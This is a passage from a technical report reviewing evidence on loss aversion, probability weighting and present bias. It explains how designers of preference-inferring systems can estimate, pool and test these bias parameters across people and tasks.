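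The order of the questions can have a similar effect. If losses rise steadily from one question to the next, some people may treat the list as a multiple-choice test and accept only the most favorable bet. Zeif and Yechiam repeated the original tasks with 400 people online. In the coin-toss task, the average λ was 1.59 when losses rose steadily and 1.32 when they came in random order. In the investment task, the average was 2.38 and the order made no significant difference.

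They then ran five studies, with 2,001 participants, in which losses were smaller than the gain as often as they were larger and came in random order. Loss aversion disappeared for small amounts. It was weak for losses averaging $40 (mean λ of 1.16) and clearer at around $100 (mean λ of 1.54). They also found an endowment effect in people who showed no loss aversion when gambling, and the two were only weakly correlated. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in the replication atlas, records this as a mixed replication of Mrkva and colleagues' work, which seems right because the original tasks reproduced the original result, but changing the list of bets removed loss aversion at small stakes.

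### How the range of offers changes λ

Walasek and Stewart had already used the list of bets to make loss aversion disappear. Their 2014 paper, *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested decision by sampling, the theory that people judge an amount by how it ranks among similar amounts they remember. If they remember $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 is larger than two of the five and has a subjective value of 2/5.

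This theory gives a different explanation of an earlier experiment, in which people considered gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20 and had a median λ of 1.93. A $10 loss and a $20 gain were each about halfway up their respective ranges. If people judge amounts by rank, the two should feel equally large, and λ should be about 2 even without a built-in aversion to losses.

To test this, Walasek and Stewart randomly assigned people to different ranges of gains and losses. They fitted the model above, including the term b for a general tendency to accept. The table shows the median λ in each group. Only the last experiment involved real money, and 82 people remained in it after exclusions.

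| Experiment | Gains to $40, losses to $20 | Both to $20 | Both to $40 | Gains to $20, losses to $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (323 people) | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 1b (382 people) | 1.59 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 3 (82 people) | 1.81 | not tested | 1.23 | 0.93 |

In their second experiment, they made the ranges of gains and losses more unequal. With gains of up to $60 and losses of up to $20, the median rose to 2.28. Reversing the ranges lowered it to 1.01, although the theory predicted a value below 1. They suggest that people who face a long run of terrible bets may pay closer attention or reject nearly all of them.

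André and De Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, objected that the groups had considered different gambles. If the model is slightly wrong, it can give different values of λ for different gambles even if people's attitudes are identical. For example, suppose people weight gains and losses equally, but the value they place on an amount is proportional to that amount raised to a power α below 1. A linear model will fit a shallower slope to gains of up to $40 than to losses of up to $20, and give a λ of roughly 2^(1 − α). With the usual α of 0.88, that is only 1.09, so this error alone cannot explain a λ of 1.79. With an α of 0.5, it would be 1.41. Other departures from the model could add to the distortion.

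When André and De Langhe compared only the gambles that every group had seen, λ no longer differed between groups. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart agreed in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced* (2021), but pointed out that the groups had accepted these gambles at very different rates. The rates differed in the way the theory predicts. For example, it predicts that people will reject an even chance of winning or losing £10 after seeing gains of up to £40 and losses of up to £20, and accept it when those ranges are swapped.

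The range of offers therefore changes what people do, but it is unclear whether it changes λ or b. Walasek and colleagues now think that experiments of this type cannot separate the two, because an increase in one looks so much like a change in the other. They also randomly split an existing set of choices between gambles into halves and estimated each person's λ from each half. People's ranks in the two halves were practically unrelated. They conclude that estimating λ from risky choices is futile. If they are right, their own average of 1.31 is as doubtful as the higher ones. In a rejoinder, André and De Langhe still did not accept the original experiments as evidence that decision by sampling causes loss aversion.

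Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024) are less pessimistic. They ran three experiments in which the same people chose between pairs of options in different contexts. Context shifted loss aversion, though not consistently, while differences between people remained fairly stable. Having people choose between two options may measure λ better than having them accept or reject a single gamble.

The range effect also complicates Zeif and Yechiam's results. A balanced list of bets stops careless answers from looking like loss aversion, but if people judge amounts by rank, it will also push λ toward 1. Their finding of no loss aversion at small stakes may therefore understate people's loss aversion outside the experiment. Walasek and Stewart suggest that small payments out of a bank account are more common than small payments in, so a given loss ranks higher among remembered losses than the same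 gain does among remembered gains. But ranking within the list does not explain why λ rose from 1.16 to 1.54 as the stakes increased, because the lists were balanced in both cases.

Loss aversion may also depend on how people learn the odds. Most experiments state them, but outside the laboratory people usually learn from experience what their choices lead to. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion*, reanalyzed the few available datasets and found no credible difference in loss aversion between the two ways of learning. In a 2026 conference abstract, *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice*, they report that loss aversion is stronger when people learn from experience, both in their meta-analysis and in a large new study. If the result holds up, average loss aversion from experiments with stated odds will be too low for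 drivers or shoppers who have learned the odds from experience. The abstract gives no values of λ, so designers cannot yet calculate how much to adjust those averages.

### What is a free hour worth?

Suppose a woman is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss in which she either wins $40 or loses a free hour. If she values both money and time linearly and nothing but loss aversion affects her choice, then her loss-aversion coefficient λ times the dollar value of the hour equals $40.

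| λ | Where the value comes from | Inferred value of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss aversion | $40 |
| 1.16 | Zeif and Yechiam, losses averaging $40 | $34.5 |
| 1.31 | Walasek and colleagues | $30.5 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues | $20.5 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | $17.8 |

A system that runs errands for her might be able to pay $25 to save her an hour. It should pay if λ is 1.31 but not if λ is 1.955. Her choices in these gambles depend only on the product of λ and the hour's value, so every row of the table predicts the same choices, and observing more coin tosses of this kind will not help the system decide.

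She can settle the matter by saying whether she would rather receive an extra free hour or $25. Both options are gains, so λ doesn't affect her answer. If she takes the hour, it is worth more than $25 to her and her λ is below 1.6. The system can then vary the amount until she is indifferent. If that happens at $20.50, her λ is 1.955.

If she chooses noisily, one answer is not enough to tell what the hour is worth to her. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth $30.5 or $20.5, and β is 0.1 per dollar. If she chooses the hour over $25.5 once, the probability of the higher value rises only from 50% to 62%. If she makes the same choice 12 times out of 20, it rises to 88%. A thousand answers about the original coin toss would leave it at 50%.

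The question works only if an extra hour is worth as much to her as the hour she might lose. If she has very little free time, she may value an hour she gives up at $40 and an extra one at only $30. The learner would then infer a λ of 1.33 even though she is only short of time. Asking about a single hour, or a few minutes, keeps this error small.

The learner could instead ask whether she would rather give up a free hour or pay $25. Both options are losses, so λ cancels out, but only if she weights lost time and lost money equally. If she thinks of the payment as ordinary spending and not as a loss, she will be indifferent at $40, and the learner will learn nothing new.

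Inertia can produce the same original choice. Suppose λ is 1, but she won't accept any gamble unless it is worth at least $5 on average. She will then be indifferent to the coin toss if the hour is worth $30, almost the same value as with λ = 1.31. In either case, the system can learn the hour's value from the question about gains, but not whether loss aversion or inertia explains her choice on the coin toss. To tell them apart, it could ask her about coin tosses for larger and smaller amounts, or have her choose between two gambles, so that doing nothing isn't an option.

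The result also depends on the rest of the formula. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 2.25 together with an exponent of 0.88. If the learner applies that exponent to the $40 and to the dollar value of the hour, the hour is worth $15.9 instead of $17.8. In the logarithmic formula that Chan and colleagues used in their simulations, a loss weight of 2.25 would make the hour worth about $4. Taking λ from one study and the shape of the value function from another can therefore cause a larger error than choosing the wrong average.

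As with ambiguity aversion, the learner cannot tell from choices whether the extra weight on losses is a bias or a preference, even if it knows λ exactly. Suppose the hour is worth $20.50 to her and λ is 1.955. If the extra weight is a bias, a system acting for her should accept the coin toss, which is worth almost $10 on average. If losing an hour upsets her that much more than gaining one pleases her, the toss is worth nothing to her.

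### Choosing a value

A system that only predicts which gambles of this kind a person will accept can use the product without estimating λ separately. A separate λ matters when a system uses choices involving losses to infer what someone would like to gain, or when it combines those choices with ones involving only gains.

If designers can ask people questions, learning their values from choices between gains is better than correcting for an assumed λ. If designers need λ, they should estimate it with the formula the learner will use and with stakes like those in the task. They should present the bets in random order and match the range of gains and losses to what people meet in that setting. A balanced range helps check whether careless answers have inflated λ, but it is not necessarily more realistic.

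Designers who have only existing records should run the inference with several values for loss aversion. For losses of a few dollars, 1 is a reasonable starting point, since the evidence for a higher value depends heavily on the list of bets. For losses of around $100, Zeif and Yechiam's 1.54 is a better one. A value of about 2 is also worth trying in both cases, because balanced lists may understate loss aversion and experience may strengthen it. If a system would pay the $25 at one of these values and refuse at another, it should ask the person whether she would rather have the hour or the money.

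## Setting a bias parameter when people differ

Even an accurate average may describe few of the people whose choices a learner observes. If half weight losses more than gains and the other half do the opposite, a learner that assumes the average λ for everyone will misinterpret the choices of both groups. Designers therefore need to know how widely a bias varies between people and how precisely it can be measured in one person.

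### Many people weight losses less than gains

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) measured attitudes to losses in representative surveys of 3,000 American adults. One survey offered 1,000 people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. This gamble loses $1 on average, so people should refuse it if they are loss-averse or weight gains and losses equally. Yet 60% accepted it, compared with 28% of a group of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Experts had predicted that 31% of the students and only 30% of the general public would accept.

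A general taste for gambling does not explain this. Only 39% of the same adults, compared with 49% of the students, preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing (worth $7.50 on average) to a certain $5.90. The public was more cautious than the students about gambles with nothing to lose, but less cautious about gambles that could lose them money.

Chapman and colleagues then estimated λ for each person with a program that chose each of 20 questions based on earlier answers. Some questions involved only gains or only losses, which helped separate λ from ordinary risk aversion. In the main sample, 57% of people had a λ below 1, which the researchers call loss tolerance. A shorter set of 10 questions gave 47% in the same sample and 55% in another sample of 2,000 people. Among students, the share ranged from 16% to 32%.

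A third of the main sample had a λ below 0.57, and another third had one between 0.57 and 1.23. The average of 1.955 from the largest meta-analysis of loss aversion is therefore too high for at least two thirds of them. Suppose several people are indifferent about taking the coin toss, which either wins them $40 or loses them a free hour. A learner that uses 1.955 will estimate that the hour is worth $20.50 to each of them, but it is worth about $33 to someone with a λ of 1.23 and $70 to someone with a λ of 0.57.

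The survey may have overstated loss tolerance or the differences between people for two reasons. First, participants' losses came out of points that the researchers had just given them, so the losses may not have felt real. But when Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people take this into account, it fit the choices very poorly. Second, the program offered bets with larger losses to people who had accepted bad bets. Since the range of offers affects how people respond to losses, this could have exaggerated the differences. But everyone in the main sample was offered the $10 and $12 gamble, and most accepted it.

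The results also suggest that much of the earlier evidence comes from an unusual population. Across eleven earlier studies, mostly of students, an average of 33% of participants were loss tolerant. In the representative sample, the figure was 31% among people under 35 with a college education. A designer who takes λ from student experiments may therefore have an estimate that is accurate for students but not for the people being modeled. Personal characteristics predict λ only weakly. The strongest predictor Chapman and colleagues examined was cognitive ability. People with higher ability tended to be more loss averse, but the correlation was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

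### How far the other parameters vary

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of the remaining prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers, covering 52,000 participants in 69 countries. For gains, the average curvature corresponds to an exponent of 0.67, well below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. Average sensitivity to probabilities was 0.68, where 1 means that people respond fully to differences in probability. A third parameter, for general optimism or pessimism about chances, averaged 0.98, so on average people showed little of either.

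These averages are precise (the 95% interval for sensitivity is 0.66 to 0.70), but they predict the next study's result poorly. Imai and colleagues put the probability that a new study would find a sensitivity below 1 at 99.2%, but the plausible values below 1 cover a wide range. The study characteristics they recorded together explained 49.5% of the real variation in curvature and only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity.

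The best predictor was how researchers asked the questions. For example, people showed less curvature when they filled in a list of choices than when they made one choice at a time. Imai and colleagues caution that other differences between the studies could be responsible. Still, a designer can rely on the literature more for the direction of these biases than for their size.

Variation between studies is also a poor guide to variation between people. A study's estimate usually averages over many participants, which hides the differences among them. Imai and colleagues say they know of no good benchmark for converting one kind of variation into the other. To learn how much people differ, researchers need many choices from each of many people.

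### Whether one bias predicts another

If biases were correlated across people, a learner could measure one or two in each person and infer the rest. Dean and Ortoleva (2015), in *Is it All Connected?*, looked for such correlations among 11 behaviors in 190 students at Brown University and found some strong ones. Students who disliked bets with unknown odds also tended to dislike bets whose odds a computer had drawn at random, with a correlation of 0.83. Students who avoided gambles with possible losses also tended to offer less for lottery tickets, with a correlation of 0.63. Dean and Ortoleva took the second result as support for the idea that loss aversion and the endowment effect have a common cause.

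The link between loss aversion and the endowment effect has not held up well outside the laboratory. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults and found an endowment effect, but little evidence that it was related to loss aversion. *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect* found in one experiment that more loss-averse people were less willing to trade what they owned, but a follow-up did not replicate the association.

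Other links predicted by theory did not appear even among the students. For example, some economists have proposed that probability weighting explains present bias, the extra pull of rewards that are available immediately, but Dean and Ortoleva found no relationship between the two. The average can mislead here too, because mean present bias was 3.6% of the later payment but the median student had none.

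Knowing one of a person's biases is of little use for setting the parameter for another, because biases are only weakly correlated. At the average correlation of 0.13 that Stango and Zinman found, one bias would explain less than 2% of the variance in another. Measurement error lowers these correlations, but correcting for it would not produce a single scale of irrationality. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Econographics*, measured 21 behaviors in 1,000 American adults and still needed six components to summarize them. To estimate several biases for an individual, a learner has to collect evidence on nearly all of them.

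### How stable individual measurements are

A value fitted to one person is useful only if it still describes her later. When Chapman and colleagues repeated their 10-question test after about six months, the correlation between people's two values of λ was 0.38. Of those who were loss tolerant the first time, 71% were loss tolerant again, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance. Individual differences in λ therefore persist, but a single short test measures them poorly.

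In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared many ways of measuring risk taking in 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and retested 109 of them after six months. Retest correlations averaged 0.46 for behavioral tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, and 0.68 for questionnaires about people's attitudes. The correlation was 0.85 for a general factor that combined many measures.

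The questionnaires are a poor substitute for the tasks. Scores on the two had an average correlation of only 0.06, and the general factor explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks. A person may consistently describe herself as cautious without giving the learner any information about how she will choose between two lotteries. The average correlation between tasks was also low, at 0.08. Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, analyzed the behavioral tasks from the same project and found that people's prospect-theory parameters were also inconsistent across tasks.

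### Four ways to set the parameter

A designer can leave the bias out, give everyone the population value, fit each person's value from her own choices, or use partial pooling, which combines her own data with the population value. The best option depends on the average size of the bias, how much it varies between people, the error in the population value, and the error in a value fitted to one person.

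This example uses invented numbers and measures bias as the natural logarithm of λ, so no loss aversion (λ = 1) is 0, and doubling λ raises the bias by as much as halving it lowers it. The mean bias is 0.5, which corresponds to a λ of 1.65. The standard deviation between people is 0.6, so about two thirds of them have a λ between 0.9 and 3.0. The designer's population value is typically wrong by 0.3. A separate fit to one person's choices is typically wrong by 0.8, or a factor of about 2.2.

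If the learner leaves the bias out, its average squared error comes from the average bias and the differences between people, and equals 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61. If it uses the population value for everyone, its error comes from those differences and the error in that value, and equals 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. Fitting each person separately removes both of these errors but adds noise because each person makes few choices. The error is then 0.8² = 0.64, slightly worse than leaving the bias out.

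### Partial pooling, step by step

Statisticians usually carry out partial pooling with a hierarchical model, which describes individual people and the population they come from at the same time. The estimation has four steps:

1. Write the human model with a separate λ for each person, so that every possible λ gives a probability for each of her choices.
2. Assume a shape for the distribution of these values in the population. The usual assumption is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with an unknown mean and spread.
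3. Estimate the mean and spread from everyone's choices together. Separate estimates vary more than people really do, because each contains an error. If their variance is 1.00 and error accounts for 0.64 of it, real differences account for the other 0.36, which is a spread of 0.6.
4. Move each person's estimate toward the population mean, and move it further if her own choices provide less information.

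Brown and colleagues applied the same method to studies of loss aversion, moving imprecise studies toward the overall mean. For people, the formulas are

pooled estimate = (1 − w) × her own estimate + w × population value

w = s² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the error of her own estimate and τ is the spread between people. In the example, w = 0.64 / (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.64. Suppose a woman's choices on their own suggest a λ of 4.5, which is 1.5 on the logarithmic scale. The pooled estimate is 0.36 × 1.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.86, or a λ of about 2.4. The learner treats part of her apparent loss aversion as a fluke, since such a high value is rare in the population.

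In practice, a Bayesian program does steps 2 to 4 together and produces a range of plausible values for each person. The learner should keep that range. Given the population mean, there is about a two in three chance that this woman's λ is between 1.5 and 3.8. If she is indifferent to the coin toss, in which she wins $40 or loses a free hour, the hour could easily be worth $11 or $27 to her, so we can't tell from the range whether a system should pay $25 to save her an hour.

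The weight of 0.36 on a person's own data is realistic for a short test, since Chapman and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.38. If λ does not change between the two sessions and the errors are unrelated, that correlation equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, which is the right weight for a person's own score.

Pooling data across people cannot add information that their choices lack. If people only accept or refuse coin tosses that would win them money or lose them free time, the learner can infer only the product of λ and the value of an hour, however many people it observes.

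### When each choice is best

The pooled estimate has an average squared error of 0.64² × 0.45 + 0.36² × 0.64 = 0.27, far below the other three. The last column of the table gives the results when the learner collects enough choices to reduce the error of a separate fit from 0.8 to 0.4, which typically takes about four times as many choices. The weight on the population value then falls to 0.31.

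| Choice | Squared error with few choices per person | Squared error with more choices per person |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the bias out | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Use the population value | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fit each person separately | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Partial pooling | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Leaving the bias out is more accurate than using the population value when the average bias is smaller than the error in the designer's estimate of that average. The spread between people doesn't affect this comparison, because neither choice accounts for it. If the mean bias were 0.2 instead of 0.5, leaving it out would give an error of 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the population value.

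This could happen with loss aversion. Chapman and colleagues found that about half of American adults have a λ below 1, so the typical value may be close to 1, or 0 on the logarithmic scale. If so, giving everyone a λ of 1.955 would add about 0.45 to the squared error, while leaving out loss aversion would add almost nothing, although both models would still be wrong about most individuals.

The population value is the only usable estimate when a user has made no choices yet or when the records do not show who made which choice. It also makes sense when individual measurements are nearly useless, as they seem to be for anchoring.

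In this example, fitting each person separately is more accurate than using the population value once the error of the separate estimates drops below about 0.67. It becomes nearly as accurate as pooling only when there is a lot of data on each person. At an error of 0.2, separate fitting and pooling both have a squared error of about 0.04, and a designer might reasonably choose separate fitting because it is simpler. Separate fitting is also safer if the designer has data on too few people to estimate how much people differ.

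Pooling has the lowest error on average. With few choices per person, though, it does worse than a separate fit for people about two standard deviations or more from the mean, roughly one person in twenty. This happens because the learner treats their unusual attitudes as noise. More choices from those people would reduce the problem, so a learner should collect extra data when someone's answers look extreme.

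### When the population has two groups

Step 2 assumes a bell curve, but people may instead fall into distinct groups. *Typology of Risk Preference* (2022) uses a statistical method to sort people into types by their risk taking in general. For λ, the share of loss-tolerant people in a survey is consistent with either a bell curve or distinct groups, as were the results on gain-loss framing.

Suppose half of all people have a λ of 0.9 and the other half have a λ of 3.0. On the logarithmic scale, the mean is still 0.5 and the spread is still 0.6, so a designer who looks only at these two numbers will miss the split. Nobody's λ is close to the population value of 1.65. If people from both groups are indifferent between the coin toss for $40 and a free hour, the hour is worth about $44 to the first group and $13 to the second. A learner that uses the population value will put it at $24 for everyone.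 It will not pay $25 to save an hour, which is a mistake for the half of its users who value the hour at $44.

Partial pooling with a bell curve reduces this problem, because each person's choices pull her estimate toward her group. But it still pulls everyone's estimate toward the middle, where nobody is. If fitting each person separately gives an error of 0.8, the average estimate of λ would be about 1.3 for the first group and 2.0 for the second.

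A mixture model would avoid this by estimating each group's value and size, and the probability that a given person belongs to each group. It helps more when there is more data. If the learner knows the population exactly but has few choices per person, the correct two-group model lowers the squared error only from 0.23 to 0.22, because it often cannot tell which group someone is in. With the larger amount of data, the error falls from 0.11 to 0.07. Designers can fit both models and compare how well each predicts choices left out of the fitting.

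## Checking that a bias carries over to a new task

A bias parameter can be right for one task and wrong for another, even when the same people do both. Most published parameters come from gambles in which the experimenter states the odds, lists every outcome and pays in money. The choices that a learner observes often lack these features. A driver isn't told the odds of a traffic jam, and someone who puts off her tax return is delaying work, not a payment. In the laboratory, loss aversion shifts with the range of bets on offer, and anchoring depends on whether the anchor seems informative. These are modest changes in procedure, and larger ones can reverse a bias.

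### Rare events: reading the odds or learning them

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve turns a stated probability of 0.1 into a weight of about 0.19, so people who read the odds act as though the event were nearly twice as likely as it is. People who learn the odds by trying an option often act as though a rare event were less likely than it is, partly because a few tries are more likely to miss the event than to show it too often. In ten tries, an event with a probability of 0.1 has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never occurring and only a 26% chance of occurring more than the expected one time.

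Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev demonstrated the difference in 2004. Some participants read a description of two options. Others started with no information and sampled outcomes from each option for as long as they liked, then made one choice that counted. The table shows the share of each group that took the gamble.

| Choice | After reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain 3 | 48% | 20% |
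| 80% chance of winning 4, or a certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |

In every row, people who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less. In the second row, for example, the rare event is the 20% chance of winning nothing, which put off most readers but few samplers.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets on choices made after sampling outcomes with 48 on choices made after reading descriptions of them, more than 70,000 choices in all. Choices consistent with underweighting the rare event were 9.7 percentage points more common after sampling than after reading. Prospect theory with its 1992 parameters also correctly predicted 13.4 percentage points fewer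 choices after sampling than after reading.

These averages combine types of choice with very different gaps. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain amount. When they chose between two gambles, it was nearly zero on one measure and much smaller on the other. A designer therefore can't apply the same correction to everyone who has learned from experience.

Small samples explain much of the gap. The median participant drew 20 outcomes across both options, and in 36% of trials at least one possible outcome never came up. But the gap remained when Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which people saw the outcomes at close to their true frequencies. Recent draws predicted choices better than early ones, but only when participants decided when to stop sampling.

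It is less clear whether people also distort the frequencies they have seen. Of 32 analyses, 12 found that people underweight rare events relative to what they saw, 14 found that they overweight them, and the rest were in between or inconclusive. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, propose that part of the gap comes from the information people get rather than how they get it. A stated probability is exact, but a frequency from a few draws leaves doubt about which option is better on average. If so, some apparent underweighting could be a sensible response to limited evidence.

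The usual pattern can also change when people still have the description. According to Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, Oprea and Vieider (2024) gave people samples from gambles that they had already read about in full. The samples added no information, but people's usual insensitivity to differences in probability disappeared.

The main lesson for a learner is to model what the person has seen. Suppose a woman who never errs chooses a donut shop, which is worth 3 to her, over a café that sells a special cake one day in ten and otherwise has nothing she wants. If she read the odds and weights them by the 1992 curve, the cake must be worth less than about 16 to her. If she weights them accurately, it must be worth less than 30. But if she learned about the café from ten visits, there is a 35% chance that she has never seen the cake, and then the learner can't infer anything from her choice about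 how much she would like it. A learner with a record of her visits can use the frequencies she experienced. If it knows only how many times she went, it can average over what she might have seen.

### Present bias: money and effort

Economists usually model present bias, the pull of the immediate, with a single factor, here called PB, that shrinks the value of everything in the future by the same proportion:

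value = u(now) + PB × (γ × u(next period) + γ² × u(period after) + …)

Here u is the value of what happens in each period and γ is the ordinary discount per period. A PB of 1 means no present bias. At 0.9, every later outcome loses a tenth of its value on top of ordinary discounting.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles that used the convex time budget method. Participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, and the researchers vary the dates and the interest rate for waiting. In most of the studies participants divide money, but in others they divide tedious work.

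The average PB was about 0.95. It was 0.98 to 0.99 for money, close enough to 1 to make little practical difference, and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort. It makes sense that the two differ, because people experience the unpleasantness of work when they do it but don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Their choices about when to be paid therefore may not reveal much about when they want to enjoy something.

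The contrast is less certain than these averages suggest. The effort figure comes from only 24 estimates in nine studies, and the less precise estimates showed more present bias, which suggests selective reporting. Two corrections for this gave a PB for effort of 0.90 and 0.93, but a third gave 0.99, which would almost eliminate the difference from money.

Other features of a study seem to matter nearly as much as the type of reward. Among the money studies, PB was about 0.04 lower when the "immediate" payment arrived by the end of the session than when it arrived later the same day. It was about 0.06 higher in field experiments than in the laboratory. Imai, Rutter and Camerer compared existing studies that varied in many ways, so these differences may have other causes. Still, they suggest that a designer should match the delay and the setting as well as the reward.

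Suppose a system schedules chores for a woman who is indifferent between doing her tax return today and clearing out the garage next week. Ignoring ordinary discounting, a PB of 0.9 implies she finds the garage 11% more unpleasant than the tax return. A PB of 0.98, taken from the money studies, implies a difference of only 2%. If she makes no other errors, a PB of 0.9 leads her to choose the more unpleasant chore only when it is the later one and less than 11% worse. Using the money figure would therefore do little harm if the system only has to recognize large differences, but it would matter if the system has to rank similar chores.

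### Does complexity carry the bias to riskless choices?

In the examples so far, changing the task weakened or reversed a bias. A bias can also appear in tasks where the theory used to explain it predicts it won't. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, reported that the patterns prospect theory describes also appear in choices that involve no risk.

He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid out the contents of one box opened at random, so it gave a 90% chance of $25. As a "mirror", it paid the total of all the boxes divided by 100, a certain $22.50. The two versions looked the same on screen and called for similar mental arithmetic, but any value other than $22.50 for the mirror was a mistake. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors in two blocks, in random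 order. Across all variants of the experiment, 673 people took part.

People overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, as prospect theory predicts, and they made errors of about the same size when valuing the mirrors. They also appeared loss averse with mirrors, where no loss was possible, and those who showed these patterns most strongly with lotteries tended to show them most strongly with mirrors. Oprea concluded that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes people make when a value is hard to work out, and are weak evidence of their tastes for risk.

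If he is right, these patterns belong in the human model used for reward inference and not in the reward function, since a person who misprices a certain $22.50 isn't expressing a preference. In that case, the patterns may also carry over to riskless tasks in which people have to combine many parts, such as adding up the charges in a phone contract.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment mostly measured confusion. Simonsohn set out the case on the research blog Data Colada. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who answered every question correctly, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Twenty-one percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a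 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

Confusion could produce the pattern by itself. Someone who picks values at random between $0 and $25 will give an average of $12.50. That is far too high for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and far too low for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. People who are careless about lotteries will also be careless about mirrors, which would explain why the errors in the two tasks correlate.

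Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the mean still supports his findings among participants who made no comprehension errors, and that the median is a poor summary of these data. In a shorter reply to the blog, he adds that he does not reject prospect theory as a description of behavior, but is asking what it describes.

The reply shows that the result depends on how one summarizes the answers, but the main objection remains. A few random answers barely move a median, but they pull a mean toward the middle of the scale, which is the distortion the critics suspect. However, dropping three quarters of the participants leaves the people who find this arithmetic easiest, so their accuracy does not show that others would value a mirror correctly once they understood it.

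Simple choices between two options are a better test, because random answers then push the results toward an even split and cannot produce the pattern. Data Colada describes such an experiment by George Wu. People took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing lotteries, but not when choosing riskless mirrors. Only half of them took the 10% lottery, so the results do not fit prospect theory perfectly. On this evidence, a designer has no good reason to build probability weighting into a model of riskless choices without testing it there.

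### Which models transfer

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, studied transfer more directly. They used many samples of data on certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a given gamble. They fitted each model on some samples and measured its errors on others. They compared two economic models, expected utility theory and prospect theory, with machine-learning methods, which find patterns in the data without a theory of choice.

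The machine-learning methods predicted better when the training and test data came from the same sample, but the economic models did better when the test data came from a new sample. A plausible reason is that a formula with a few parameters still gives sensible predictions for gambles unlike those it was fitted to, while a flexible method has little basis for predictions about them.

This supports writing biases as formulas, but only for transfer between similar tasks, because every sample in the study involved valuing gambles. Andrews and colleagues also give ranges for the error to expect in a new domain, but these are guaranteed only if the new domain is drawn from the same population of domains as the old ones. Moving from gambles to chatbot answers doesn't meet that condition.

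Even two tasks that both use gambles can give different estimates of a bias. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues found that people responded more strongly to differences in probability when the probabilities varied down a list of choices than when the certain amount varied. A fair share of the estimates from lists with varying probabilities showed too much sensitivity to probability, the reverse of the usual bias.

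### A test before importing a parameter

A designer can check whether a bias carries over from task A, where researchers measured it, to task B, where the learner will work.

1. Fit the human model, including the bias, to choices in task A.
2. Collect choices in task B between options whose values to each person are already known, for example because she has priced them separately under conditions that avoid the bias. If the values are unknown, the learner can adjust them to hide a wrong bias. The participants should come from the same population as those in task A, since otherwise a failure could be due to the people and not the task.
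3. Set aside part of the task B data for scoring. Use the other part to fit three models: one with the bias fixed at its size from task A, one with no bias and only noise, and one with the bias refitted.
4. Compare the three models' log losses on the choices that were set aside.

All three models should have their rationality parameter β fitted in task B. People may be more careful in one task than the other, and a β taken from task A would make the bias seem to carry over less well than it does.

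Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log loss is 0.66 with the imported bias, 0.62 with noise only and 0.55 with the refitted bias. Guessing at random between two options gives 0.69. The refitted model beats the noise-only model, so the bias is present in task B. The imported model does worse than the noise-only model, so using the size from task A makes predictions worse than leaving the bias out. A designer who didn't test the refitted model would wrongly conclude that the bias doesn't exist in task B, and one who didn't test the imported model would miss that importing the bias makes predictions worse.

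If the bias does not carry over to task B, the refitted parameter shows whether it is much weaker there or reversed, as it can be when people learn about rare events by sampling. The order of scores would be the same in either case.

The differences also have to be larger than chance would be likely to produce. The designer can calculate how much better one model did than another on each choice, then find the standard error of the average difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for 500 independent choices is about 0.022. The advantage of refitting, 0.07, is then about three standard errors, but the harm from importing, 0.04, is less than two. With 2,000 choices, both would be clear. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the designer should calculate the standard error across people rather than choices, and will need more data than this.

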